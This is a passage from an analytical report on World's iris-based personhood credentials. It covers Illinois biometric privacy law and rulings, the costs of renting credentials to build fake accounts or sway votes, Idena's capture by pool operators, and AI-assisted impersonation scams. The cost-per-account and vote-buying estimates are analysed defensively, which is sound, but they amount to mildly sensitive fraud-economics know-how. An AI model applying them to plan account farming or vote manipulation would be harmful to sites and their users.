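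The Act protects "biometric identifiers", which are retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. A photograph is not a biometric identifier, but a company can make a scan of face geometry from it. The Act also protects biometric information, meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone. The legislature passed these protections because people can change a stolen social security number but not their bodies.

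A company that handles such data has five main duties:

- It must publish a schedule for destroying the data and keep to it. The deadline is when the original purpose is satisfied or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
- Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. An electronic signature is enough.
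- It may not disclose the data without consent, except to complete a financial transaction the person requested or to comply with the law or a warrant.
- It may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the data.
- It must protect the data at least as well as its other sensitive information.

Someone who wins in court can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is larger. The court can also award lawyers' fees and order the company to change its practices.

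The Act doesn't require a scan to be necessary, which was the main issue the Spanish regulator raised with World. Unlike Kenyan law, it also doesn't require consent to be free of financial pressure. Companies need a release to "purchase" a scan, so the legislature seems to have expected such payments. An employer may even make the release a condition of the job. Offering free WLD might therefore be lawful in Chicago, but an agent could not lawfully tap "accept" for Maria, because she or her legal representative has to sign.

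### How many violations one person can claim

The Act had little effect until courts decided who could sue under it. *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) concerned an amusement park that took a season pass holder's fingerprint. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation of the Act without showing any further injury.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises each time a company unlawfully scans or transmits someone's biometric data. White Castle's employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use company computers. The company had warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

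The legislature changed the rule, effective 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once. Repeated disclosures to the same recipient also count as one violation.

Trial judges mostly decided that the amendment didn't cover lawsuits already under way. One of them kept that view but allowed an early appeal on the question, as Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit On The Retroactivity* describes. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed that judge in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. It reasoned that the amendment affects only the damages, not what companies must do, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

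Reginald Clay alleged that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprint 1,500 times. The law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein notes that he could have claimed up to $7.5 million under the old rule. He can now claim no more than $5,000 for the scans.

The question isn't fully settled because the Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. No Illinois appellate court had addressed the point at the time, and state courts may disagree, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. This uncertainty affects only scans made before August 2024.

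The lower damages have not ended such cases. In August 2026 a federal judge let a class action against Union Pacific go ahead for potentially more than 22,000 truck drivers, as Bilyk (2026) reported in *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific*. At $5,000 each, damages for 22,000 drivers would still total $110 million.

### What 50,000 enrolments could cost

Suppose World enrolled 50,000 people in Illinois with a defective release. The table shows the most they could claim under the fixed amounts in the Act.

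| Violations for each person | If negligent | If intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| One scan | $50 million | $250 million |
| One scan and one later rescan, under the 2023 rule | $100 million | $500 million |
| One scan and one later rescan, since August 2024 | $50 million | $250 million |
| One scan, and disclosure to four operators without consent | $250 million | $1.25 billion |

The last row matters because World sends pieces of each iris code to four operators. The amendment merges repeated disclosures only when they go to the same recipient, so four operators could mean four violations. The lawyers Kogan and Eisen (2026) describe the limit in *BIPA Game Changer* as one recovery per person for each type of violation. On that reading, the last row would fall to $100 million or $500 million. Either figure applies only if a piece of a code counts as protected data.

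Companies rarely pay amounts like these. *Clay* strengthens the argument that judges may award less than the fixed amounts, according to Vedder Price's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026). Settlements are also much lower. ID Tech's *Kenvue Agrees to $4.7M BIPA Settlement Over Neutrogena Skin-Scanning App* reports that the maker of Neutrogena agreed to pay $4.7 million over an app that about 11,000 Illinois residents had used. That is about $427 each before lawyers' fees. At the same rate, a settlement covering 50,000 people would total about $21 million.

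World could avoid nearly all of this exposure with a properly written notice and a signature on Maria's phone.

### An Orb in Chicago

The Act explicitly covers iris scans, and the Orb makes one before it splits any data into pieces. World would therefore need Maria's release even if the pieces were useless to a thief.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the pieces themselves. The Act covers biometric information "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", and each piece is computed from Maria's iris code. But the information must be "used to identify an individual", and World can argue, as it does in Europe, that it checks only whether she is new.

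A ruling against Meta about voice recordings weakens that argument. Judge Susan Illston held that it doesn't matter whether the company did identify the plaintiff, because the Act "applies if it could", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. No single operator could identify Maria from its piece, but the operators together can recognise her when she comes back. This is only one trial judge's view, and she was deciding whether the case should go to trial, not whether Meta had broken the law.

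World could point to a more favourable remark in *Cisneros v. Nuance*, a 2026 case about a voice check for callers. The appeals judges wrote that "one-way systems of this kind are inherently secure", because the stored data can confirm a caller's identity but can't be used to imitate the voice (LAW.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026)). Nobody can use Maria's iris code to log in as her either. But the judges made the remark while discussing whether someone can sue in federal court over a missing retention schedule when no data has leaked, a question they left undecided. They accepted that people can sue over collection without a release.

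World would find the destruction deadline harder to meet than the release requirement. It needs to keep Maria's code for later comparisons, but a critic could say that the code's original purpose ended when she received her credential. World could answer by stating the later comparisons in its notice. Even then, it would have to destroy the code within three years of her last interaction with the company. Someone who enrolled for the free tokens and never opened the app again could then enrol a second time, so World would need to cancel the old credential.

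### Can an enrolment business make money?

Unlike the ban on disclosure, the ban on profiting has no exception for consent, so if World's business counts as profiting from iris data, Maria's signature can't make it lawful.

World sells verification to dating apps, banks and other clients, and it can do so only because it recognises people by their irises. On a broad reading of "otherwise profit", that would violate the Illinois law.

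The words before "otherwise profit" suggest a narrower reading. Selling, leasing and trading all involve giving someone else the data for something of value, so the phrase may cover only similar deals. World's clients receive a proof that someone is unique, not an iris code. The legislature's findings support this reading. They express the hope that biometrics will streamline transactions, and they mention pilot schemes for finger-scan payments in grocery stores and petrol stations. The law was meant to regulate these schemes, but a ban on every paid use of biometrics would have ended them.

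The narrower reading therefore seems more likely to succeed, but it would still stop World from selling iris images, whatever people had signed. It is less clear whether World could train AI models on the images and sell the models, since the data would have helped make the product. The amendment's limit on damages doesn't mention this ban, so it is also unclear how many violations each person could claim.

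### A face check that stays on the phone

World's app checks the user's face, apparently on the phone. The Seventh Circuit ruled on a similar arrangement on 7 August 2026. Samsung's photo app scans faces in a user's pictures, turns each into a template and groups pictures of the same person. Customers sued Samsung because it had not asked for a release.

The customers lost because a company possesses or collects data under the Act only if it has some control over the data, according to the opinion in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* on FindLaw. They had not plausibly alleged that Samsung could read or use the templates. The judges compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face onto paper, because the prism's manufacturer doesn't control the artist's portraits.

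The customers also said that they couldn't turn the feature off, but the judges distinguished control of the software from control of the data. World's influence over the app, which troubled the Spanish regulator, would therefore probably not be enough in Illinois, provided that World couldn't reach the images on people's phones. Uploading the images to recalculate an iris code would be different, because World's system would then receive the data.

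The distinction also explains why the ruling wouldn't protect the Orb. Samsung's customers took the pictures with their own devices, while an Orb belongs to the business enrolling people. The Orb is closer to the amusement park's fingerprint reader, which the judges cited as a typical case for the Act.

Apple may also benefit from the Samsung ruling, which rejected the reasoning of an earlier decision against the company. In June 2026, a judge let three classes of iPhone users sue Apple over face recognition in its Photos app (Bloomberg Law, *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit*, 2026). The Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal, and Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, put the company's exposure at up to $32.5 billion. The same court issued the Samsung ruling four days after Young's article.

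### Companies that check identity for others

Many websites hire a company to compare a user's selfie with an identity document. These companies have been easy to sue because the user deals mainly with the website and may never see the company's terms.

Onfido made the largest payment among the vendors described here. In 2023 it agreed to pay $28.5 million to settle biometric claims after two people had uploaded selfies and their Illinois identity cards to its clients' apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *ID Verifier Onfido to Pay $28.5 Million Over Biometric Claims* (2023). Orrick's *ID verifier to pay $28.5 million to settle BIPA allegations* (2023) explains that the court had refused Onfido's request to move the dispute to private arbitration.

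Veriff paid $4 million to settle, or between $300 and $600 for each person in the class (Biometric Update's *Veriff settles BIPA claim for $4M*). Incode agreed to the same total, according to ID Tech's *Incode Agrees to $4M Settlement in Illinois Biometric Privacy Lawsuit*. The settlements show what each company was willing to pay to avoid the risk of a trial, but not whether it had broken the law.

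Lawsuits can change how companies behave. Jumio proposed a $7 million settlement covering scans up to 23 December 2019, when it added information for Illinois residents to its privacy policy (Biometric Update's *Jumio looks to settle biometric data privacy class action for $7M*). It was later sued again over checks for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Act exempts financial institutions, but in 2023 a judge declined to dismiss that case because Jumio had not shown that Binance was one (Biometric Update's *Judge keeps biometric data privacy lawsuit against Jumio alive for now*).

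Federal appeals courts have since applied that exemption to vendors. *Cisneros* concerned Nuance, which checked the voices of people who telephoned the broker Charles Schwab. The Act borrows its definition of a financial institution from federal law, which includes businesses whose activities the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking. One of these activities is "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions". The Seventh Circuit therefore held Nuance exempt to the extent that it authenticated Schwab's customers in financial transactions. Another federal appeals court had exempted the voice-authentication company Pindrop in May 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

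World might try the same defence, since checking people is its main business and the federal wording covers nonfinancial transactions. But both rulings involved financial services, and a city forum isn't a financial service. World would also have to argue that it authenticates identity, even though it has told European regulators that it doesn't identify anyone.

### A site that sees only a token

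The city forum would be much safer legally if it accepted a credential instead of hiring a vendor to scan faces. It would receive either a token or a zero-knowledge proof with a nullifier, none of which contains biometric data. World's nullifiers also aren't "based on" a biometric identifier, because World computes them from a secret that Maria's phone generated, not from her iris. The forum therefore wouldn't need a release.

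Hiring a vendor doesn't protect a site in the same way. Walmart used the vendor Persona to check its delivery drivers' selfies, but the drivers brought their claims against Walmart, which settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois biometric data privacy lawsuit merry-go-round keeps spinning*.

The Act exempts state and local agencies, so an Illinois town hall could check its residents' faces without following it. Contractors are also exempt while working for these agencies, but they can't always rely on this. Union Pacific lost that argument in the truck drivers' case (Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*).

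### Does World scan people in Illinois?

World launched in the United States in May 2025 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville and San Francisco (Oramas, 2025, *Worldcoin Launches in the US, Offering Free Crypto for Eyeball Scans*). It had previously tested the Orb in the country only on a limited scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman-Backed Startup Rolls Out Eyeball-Scanning Tech Across US* (2025). None of the six cities is in Illinois. The Act may be one reason, but World also left out New York.

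Nobody appears to have sued World under the Act. A Chicago resident who visited an Orb in Nashville would probably lose a suit, because the court in the Pindrop case held that the Act doesn't apply to collection that takes place mainly outside Illinois. The outcome could be different if World put Orbs in its clients' Chicago offices.

### Texas and Washington

World's Orbs in Austin come under a Texas law that also covers iris scans and requires notice and consent. Maria couldn't sue under it, because only the state's attorney general can, for up to $25,000 per violation. The cost can still be high. Google paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims about face recognition and the tracking of people's searches and locations, according to Digital Money Box's *Alarm bells ring in US over OpenAI’s crypto project World*.

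Washington's 2017 biometric law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The state later passed a health data law that covers biometric data and lets people sue, so Illinois is no longer the only state where people can sue over a scan. But it is still the only one with a dedicated biometric law that gives them that right, as Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) notes.

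Private lawsuits have produced far more money than the European orders against World. Meta, Google and TikTok alone have paid over $800 million to settle claims under the Illinois Act, according to *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026).

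## How many fake accounts a credential can prevent

Iris scans and identity wallets are easier to justify if they prevent many fake accounts. The number depends on the quotas issuers set and on what people charge to lend out their credentials.

### The bound and its two conditions

Porcelli's bound, N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + …, limits the number of separate visitors one person can appear as on a site in one epoch (N) to the sum of the accepted issuers' quotas (k₁, k₂, …). If the site opens one account per use, N is also the number of accounts that person can open in an epoch. The bound also limits how much one person can copy. If each visit lasts up to 24 hours and allows 60 pages an hour, someone with four visits per epoch can fetch at most 5,760 pages, whether they read the pages themselves or use a program.

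The formula assumes that every accepted issuer is honest, which cryptography can't enforce. It also assumes that each person enrols only once with each issuer. Today's European wallets don't ensure this, because they allow several pseudonyms per person. World comes closer with its uniqueness check, though some repeat attempts probably get through. So the formula describes how the wallets should eventually work, and is roughly true of World now.

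Even when both conditions hold, the bound applies to each person separately. An attacker who needs more accounts can look for more people.

### What 10,000 accounts would cost

Suppose a site accepts two issuers, one with a quota of one and the other with a quota of three. Each person can open four accounts, so an attacker needs 2,500 people to open 10,000 accounts. If each person charges $25, the attacker pays $62,500. Porcelli notes that in 2010 people solved CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per 1,000, so solving 10,000 cost about $10. Even at the highest price that Ousat and colleagues found in 2026, solving 10,000 would cost $50.

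The result depends heavily on the quotas:

| Issuers the site accepts | Accounts per person | People needed | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a quota of 1 | 1 | 10,000 | $250,000 |
| Two, with quotas of 1 and 3 | 4 | 2,500 | $62,500 |
| Ten, with a quota of 3 each | 30 | 334 | $8,350 |
| One, with a quota of 300 | 300 | 34 | $850 |

The last row uses the 300 tokens a month that Maria might need for ordinary browsing. A credential with that quota adds little protection against fake accounts.

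With quotas of one and three, each account costs the attacker $6.25. An attacker who can make $20 from an account would still pay that, but one who can make only $5 would not.

### What people charge

The $25 is an assumption with some basis in a study of RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 where AI agents hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on one day that month and found a median pay of $25 per worker. That median covers every kind of task, including honest ones.

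Eight of the listings sought accounts in bulk, at a median price of $13. One offered $12 to $15 for creating a US Gmail account with a Google phone number, and drew 87 applications for up to 100 places. Another offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. Five more paid $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who joined an exchange through a referral link and passed its identity check. Those five are the closest to renting out a personhood credential, because the worker had to be a real person with documents. At $4 each, paying the 2,500 people in the example would cost $10,000.

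These are advertised prices, which few people may have received. The median listing drew 29 applications, but requesters had filled only 0.8% of the places on offer. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing required, and was never accepted or paid. Real prices could be higher, since workers who expect to be cheated may want more. Recruiting could also have become easier, because requesters posted about a third of the listings through software interfaces instead of the website.

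People have also reportedly bought World enrolments. In May 2023, two months before World's public launch, people in China, where World did not operate, were getting iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. World replied that the main problem was the sale of verified World IDs through third-party apps.

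In both kinds of sale, World's uniqueness check would have worked correctly. Each person scanned could get only one World ID, but somebody else controlled it. It is unclear how many accounts changed hands. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT has since argued that the black market weakened the project's original purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

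### How renting took over Idena

The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, all members worldwide had to solve six picture puzzles in two minutes at the same time, so very few people could complete the test for two accounts. Idena also discouraged sales by locking 20% of each account's earnings inside it, because a seller who still knew the account's secret key could withdraw that money right after the sale, which also closed the account.

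Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* that these defences kept out bots and limited trade in accounts. Operators got around them by paying people in local currency to take each test, while keeping the keys and rewards themselves. One Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 such people, and an Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

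An account earned a median of $14 per round for about 15 minutes of work, while the median wage was about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator could therefore pay more than the local wage and still keep most of the reward.

By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and 48% of its rewards. Three of them held about 19% of the accounts. Over the previous 11 months, the share of accounts that people ran on their own had fallen from 62% to 27%.

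Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. They used public transactions to infer who controlled the accounts. In all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, members' accounts acted at the same moment or one right after another, and the money went to the operator. This is good evidence that operators held the keys, but weaker evidence that they deceived the members, some of whom may have been happy with the arrangement. A website trying to count people has the same problem whether or not the members were deceived.

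Idena's experience is less informative about votes. From March 2021, members could openly join a pool, which then had a single vote however many accounts it contained. By May 2022, large pools held 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. An operator could have withdrawn accounts from a pool and, after three more rounds, voted with each of them, but Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no one do this, apparently because the operators preferred the money.

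Idena also paid every account regularly just for passing the test. The city forum pays nothing, so only someone who cared about the result of a vote would have reason to hire people to join it.

### Making it riskier to rent out a credential

One possible deterrent is to reveal the identity of anyone who exceeds the quota. Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues (2025), in *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens*, propose tokens that, as Porcelli describes them, reveal their owner after more than a set number of uses in one place. A simplified version with a limit of one shows how this can work:

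1. Maria's phone holds her identity number, 7, and a secret number for this site and month, 4.
2. The site sends a random number, 2. The phone multiplies it by 4, adds 7 and replies with 15. The site can't work out the 7, because a different secret number would have given 15 for a different identity.
3. If Maria uses the credential again, the site sends another random number, say 5, and the phone has to reply with 27.
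4. The replies differ by 12 and the random numbers by 3, so the secret number is 4. Subtracting 2 × 4 from 15 gives 7, which identifies Maria.

The phone would also have to prove in zero knowledge that it had calculated each reply correctly. The site could then enforce the limit without an issuer keeping count.

This method stops Maria from selling the same use to several buyers, and she also has to trust a buyer not to overuse her credential. But someone who sells exactly their quota stays anonymous, so the method doesn't stop ordinary renting. It can also expose the identity of honest people. A thief with Maria's phone could unmask her on purpose, and a software fault could unmask her by using her credential twice.

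Another approach makes renting out a credential financially risky. *Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding* (Durak, Marco and colleagues, 2024) describes tokens that can be spent only by someone who knows a valuable secret tied to them. The secret could be the key to a wallet with money in it, so Maria wouldn't want to give the key to a buyer. However, she could keep the secret and help the buyer spend the token, for example by having her phone answer the site's questions remotely.

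*No Honor Among Crooks* (Kretzler and Li, 2025) closes this gap. In its design, any buyer who can spend the token either already knows the secret or can steal it undetected while the seller helps. Maria would therefore risk her wallet each time she helped a stranger.

The deterrent works only if the seller has something to lose. On Idena, the operators often held the keys from the start, and many of the people they hired didn't know what the keys were for. An operator could also set up a phone with an empty wallet for each recruit. A buyer who wants to hire the same people every month has a reason not to rob them. Honest users would have to link something valuable to a credential that is supposed to reveal nothing about them. A thief would gain more from stealing that credential, and Maria would take a risk by helping her elderly father log in. Porcelli adds that both this design and the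 one that unmasks overuse would need new cryptographic features in the wallet.

An issuer could instead check the holder's face again whenever they use the credential. World's banking tools, launched in October 2026, combine credentials with liveness checks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). A face check can stop someone from selling a credential in a single transaction, because the buyer needs the seller to return. But Idena's hired members returned round after round because the operators kept paying them.

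Repeated checks limit the number of accounts only if each person can pass just a few of them. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) gives the maximum number of accounts an attacker can keep active as m × τ, where m is the number of people the attacker has and τ is the most checks each can pass in a given period. If a check takes one minute and people can take it at any time of the month, τ is in the thousands. Idena kept τ at two or three by testing everyone at once, which is awkward for people who are asleep or at work. Comparing each face with the one enrolled would limit people to their own credentials, whenever they took the check.

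*Human Challenge Oracle* proposes short puzzles and assumes that people can solve them faster than software. The CAPTCHA results make that assumption risky. Face checks don't depend on puzzles, but they use more sensitive data. If the issuer compares the faces, it receives biometric data and learns when Maria uses her credential. If her phone compares them, the issuer learns much less but has to trust a phone that the attacker may control.

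The simplest measure is a quota of one, which in the example raises the attacker's cost from $62,500 to $250,000 if the site accepts a single issuer. Anyone who rented out their credential would also give up their own place on the site. That would deter residents who want to vote on the budget, but not people who never planned to visit the forum. A quota of one therefore deters renting best when the issuer enrols only people who are likely to use the site, as a town hall does. It also reduces privacy in the way Buterin warned about, because Maria couldn't open a second account under another name.

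### Do the limits hold against a rich attacker?

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines how the cost of an attack grows over time. It defines C(s, T) as the least an attacker must spend to have as much influence as s ordinary participants for T periods.

An attacker can divide money and computers among any number of accounts, move them between accounts and reuse them in the next period. If a system gives influence in proportion to such resources, the attacker buys them only once, so the cost per participant per period falls towards zero as s and T grow.

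In the opposite case, the resource belongs to one participant, can't be transferred and expires at the end of each period. Each of the s accounts then needs its own minimum amount, r, in each of the T periods, so C(s, T) is at least r × s × T, which grows in proportion to both the number of accounts and the number of periods.

A personhood credential can fall into either group. If the attacker buys 2,500 people's credentials outright for $25 each and uses the 10,000 accounts for a year, the total is still $62,500, or about 52 cents per account per month. If monthly face checks force the attacker to pay the same people again every month, the year costs $750,000 and the price stays at $6.25 per account per month.

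*Scarcity Is Not Enough* groups World ID with systems where costs keep growing, provided that people can't resell or share their credentials. *Human Challenge Oracle*, by three of the same four researchers, says that one-time enrolment imposes no such continuing cost. The second description fits better when a buyer can keep using a World ID without its original owner.

Even with monthly checks, a rich attacker can get more accounts by paying more. The proof rules out a bulk discount but doesn't cap the number of accounts, so $7.5 million would buy 100,000 for a year, which a government could afford. The proof also depends on a rule against transfers, and Maleki and colleagues concede that markets in rented identities could get around it. Recruiting thousands of people without anyone reporting it may be harder than paying for them, but Idena's operators recruited well over a thousand.

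### Which uses gain the most

Credentials probably help most with sign-up bonuses, because the company can compare the bonus with the price of a rented account. If an account rents for $6.25, a fraudster would profit from a $20 bonus but lose money on a $5 one. The company could lower the bonus, or accept credentials from fewer issuers until an account cost more than $20.

Large open polls would also benefit a lot from credentials. Someone can now add 10,000 votes for the price of solving some puzzles. With credentials, those votes would cost $62,500, and few people would pay that to change the result of a non-binding poll.

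A credential would prevent only some fake reviews. It would make it expensive for one company to post thousands of them, but a restaurant with 20 reviews could add 20 fake ones for $125. The owner could also ask friends to post reviews with their own credentials.

Credentials give the least protection in small votes with something at stake. Thirty extra votes might decide a close budget vote on the forum. With quotas of one and three, that takes eight people and $200. With a quota of one, it takes 30 people and $750, which a builder hoping for a contract might be willing to pay. A buyer who controls the credentials can cast the votes directly and doesn't have to trust the sellers. The city would need other protection against vote buying.

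### A field trial

World reserved some tickets to the singer Ricardo Arjona's November 2025 concerts in Guatemala for people with World ID. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as credentials expand* cites the company's figure that bots made up 86.5% of traffic on major ticketing sites in 2024. That figure doesn't show whether the credential kept tickets away from scalpers. The organisers could have tested this by comparing how many reserved and ordinary tickets appeared on resale sites.

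A sign-up bonus would allow a better test. A company that offers $20 to new customers could randomly divide 60 towns into three groups. Customers in the first group would solve a puzzle, those in the second would show a credential with a quota of one, and those in the third would show the same credential and pass a monthly face check. The company should assign whole towns because recruiters work through local contacts.

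Fraud would be difficult to measure, since an unlinkable credential also prevents the company from seeing who has rented one. The company could hire independent testers, give them the same budget in each group and see how many accounts they could obtain. The online essay *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests a suitable measure, the cost to an attacker of the second, third and later accounts. The company could also ask a random sample of customers whether they knew about the accounts in their names.

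The trial would have to count honest people who gave up or couldn't enrol, as well as fraud. It would also need comparison towns where the company used puzzles and no credential was offered nearby, because attackers blocked in one town might move to the next and exaggerate the credential's effect. It should run for at least a year, since Idena's pools took time to grow. If testers could still buy a hundredth account for less than $20 at the end, fraud would remain profitable and the credential would have failed as a defence against it.

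## Impersonation, and AI agents acting for people

A limit on accounts per person does little against a scammer who needs only one. In many reported frauds, someone pretends to be a relative, a company or a government office. A personhood credential shows that some person vouches for an account, but not that this person is who they claim to be or that a human wrote the account's messages. If finch21 tells Maria that he is her brother and needs money, a valid credential proves only that an enrolled person is asking, or has set up a program to ask.

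### What the official figures count

In 2025, the latest year with full figures, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams. Reported losses rose by nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. Reports of people posing as government offices rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. The FTC told Congress that losses to investment scams were even higher, at over $7.9 billion, with an average of more than $10,000 per person.

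These totals include scams with and without AI. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report, which recorded 22,364 of them and nearly $893 million in losses (HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). Those losses were about 4% of all online crime losses reported to the FBI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the FBI said the count could be too low (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

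The AI total also covers calls in which scammers use a cloned voice to pose as a family member in trouble. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. ASIS International reports that business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email accounts to redirect payments, cost $3 billion, including cases with and without AI.

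None of these figures show how much money a personhood credential would have saved. The share is probably small, because most swindlers are real people who could get a credential themselves. The case for credentials is strongest for investment fraud that relies on thousands of fake profiles, because each profile would be harder to create.

### Five cases

| Case | Would a personhood credential help? | Reason |
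|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice phones Maria and claims to be her brother | No | She can't ask a caller for a credential, and the caller may have a valid one |
| A fake executive on a video call orders a payment | No | The criminal behind the false face is a person and can enrol |
| A thief logs in to wren84 with Maria's password | Only if the forum has tied the account to her credential | Otherwise the thief can show their own |
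| One fraudster uses AI to hold hundreds of conversations | Partly | It limits the number of accounts, but one account can hold many conversations |
| wren84 contacts someone she has dealt with before | Yes, if she has the same pseudonym on the site each time | The pseudonym shows that the same credential is in use, without giving a name |

Whether a credential protects a stolen account depends on how the site uses it. In the earlier example with small numbers, Maria's nullifier at the forum is 8. Suppose the forum stored the 8 with the account wren84 and asked for a new proof before each vote. A thief who used Tomás's credential would produce 12, and the forum would refuse the vote. If the forum asked only for proof that the visitor is a person, the thief would pass.

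The same weakness could affect electronic signatures. DocuSign is working with World so that signers can prove they are "human and not a bot", according to a World press release. A thief who had taken over a signer's account could prove that too, so DocuSign would need to check that the signer is the same person as before.

A pseudonym helps only from the second contact onwards. Tomás can use it to recognise wren84 as the resident who sold him a bicycle last year, but it couldn't have helped him decide then whether to trust her. World's April 2026 upgrade also introduced single-use nullifiers. These codes improve anonymity, but because they change every time, the site would need another way to recognise wren84 when she returns.

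AI makes the fourth case worse. A fraudster used to need time or hired help to write to each victim. Now a program can write to 500 people from one dating profile, so the app would have to limit messages as well as accounts. Tinder gives users in Japan, the United States and some other markets a badge if they verify with an Orb. For a limited time, they also get five free Boosts, which push a profile to the top in the local area. A romance scammer could get both by having an Orb scan their own eyes, and the badge might make their lies more convincing.

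### Adding a name or a face

To stop impersonation, Maria needs a link between the person contacting her and someone she already knows, and she may already have one. The FTC advises people who receive a suspicious toll message to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real. Maria can likewise hang up and call her brother's usual number, which requires no credential or new data.

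When someone can't verify a caller by calling back, a technical check could work instead. A woman and her brother, for example, could scan each other's phones when they meet, so that each phone could later recognise the other. Each phone would hold a record of who knows whom, which could reveal a lot if it leaked. A company could also keep a directory that matches employees' names to their credentials. The directory is personal data, and the company could recognise employees every time they used their credentials at work. Using separate pseudonyms on other sites would still hide what the employees did there.

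The other addition is a live face match, which compares the face on a call with a stored picture. It can detect a face that software has drawn over someone else's, but it needs that stored picture and processes biometric data, so it raises the same legal questions about necessity and consent.

### World's check for video calls

World's tool for the video service Zoom uses a face match to catch fake executives, such as those in a 2025 attack on a multinational company in Singapore that The Next Web (2026) describes. Zoom (2026) and World explain how it works:

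1. Maria enrols at an Orb, which signs a picture of her face.
2. When she joins a call, she takes a selfie in World's app, which checks that she is a live person.
3. The app compares the Orb's picture, the selfie and a frame of the video that the other participants see.
4. If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on her video.

A host can require the check before anyone joins, or ask any participant for it during the call.

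If a criminal with a World ID uses software to look like the finance director, their selfie matches the Orb's picture but the video frame doesn't, so no badge appears. Colleagues who know the director's face can rely on the badge much more than on the video alone.

The badge is less useful to people who have never seen the director. The Orb doesn't record a name, so a criminal who shows their own face and claims to be the new finance director would still get a badge. Zoom claims only that a participant is human and "matches their enrollment", but Roberts (2026), in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describes the badge as showing that people are who they claim to be. That is true only if someone has connected the enrolment to a name, for example in a company directory.

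The check analyses only video, so it doesn't protect against the cloned voice on the phone. It also can't show whether Maria is reading out text that an AI wrote. Neither Zoom's announcement nor World's gives error rates for the match, so it is hard to judge how many fakes would get through or how many real participants would fail.

The comparison runs on Maria's device, and World says no personal data leaves her phone. That exposes her much less than a central database of faces would. But the badge shows her colleagues that she has visited an Orb, and they may infer from a missing badge that someone has refused.

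### The October offer to banks

On 18 October 2026 World launched a package for banks and financial firms, its first product for a particular industry. It combines the World ID app, the Zoom check and a tool for AI agents. World named OpenExchange, Outtake and the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds as "design partners". Abrams (2026) reports in *World launches World ID suite for banks* that World did not name a bank that uses the package. No bank appears to have confirmed using it by early December.

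Banks may gain less from proof of personhood than other sites do. A bank already has to know its customers' names, so learning that a customer is a unique but unnamed person adds little. The face match could help more when an employee approves a large transfer by video.

Companies that accept World ID can also choose how strict the proof must be: a selfie, an identity document or an Orb scan, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). So a customer who sees that a company "uses World ID" doesn't know which check it relies on.

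### When the visitor is somebody's agent

Some website visitors are now programs that people have sent. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta has a rival called Muse.

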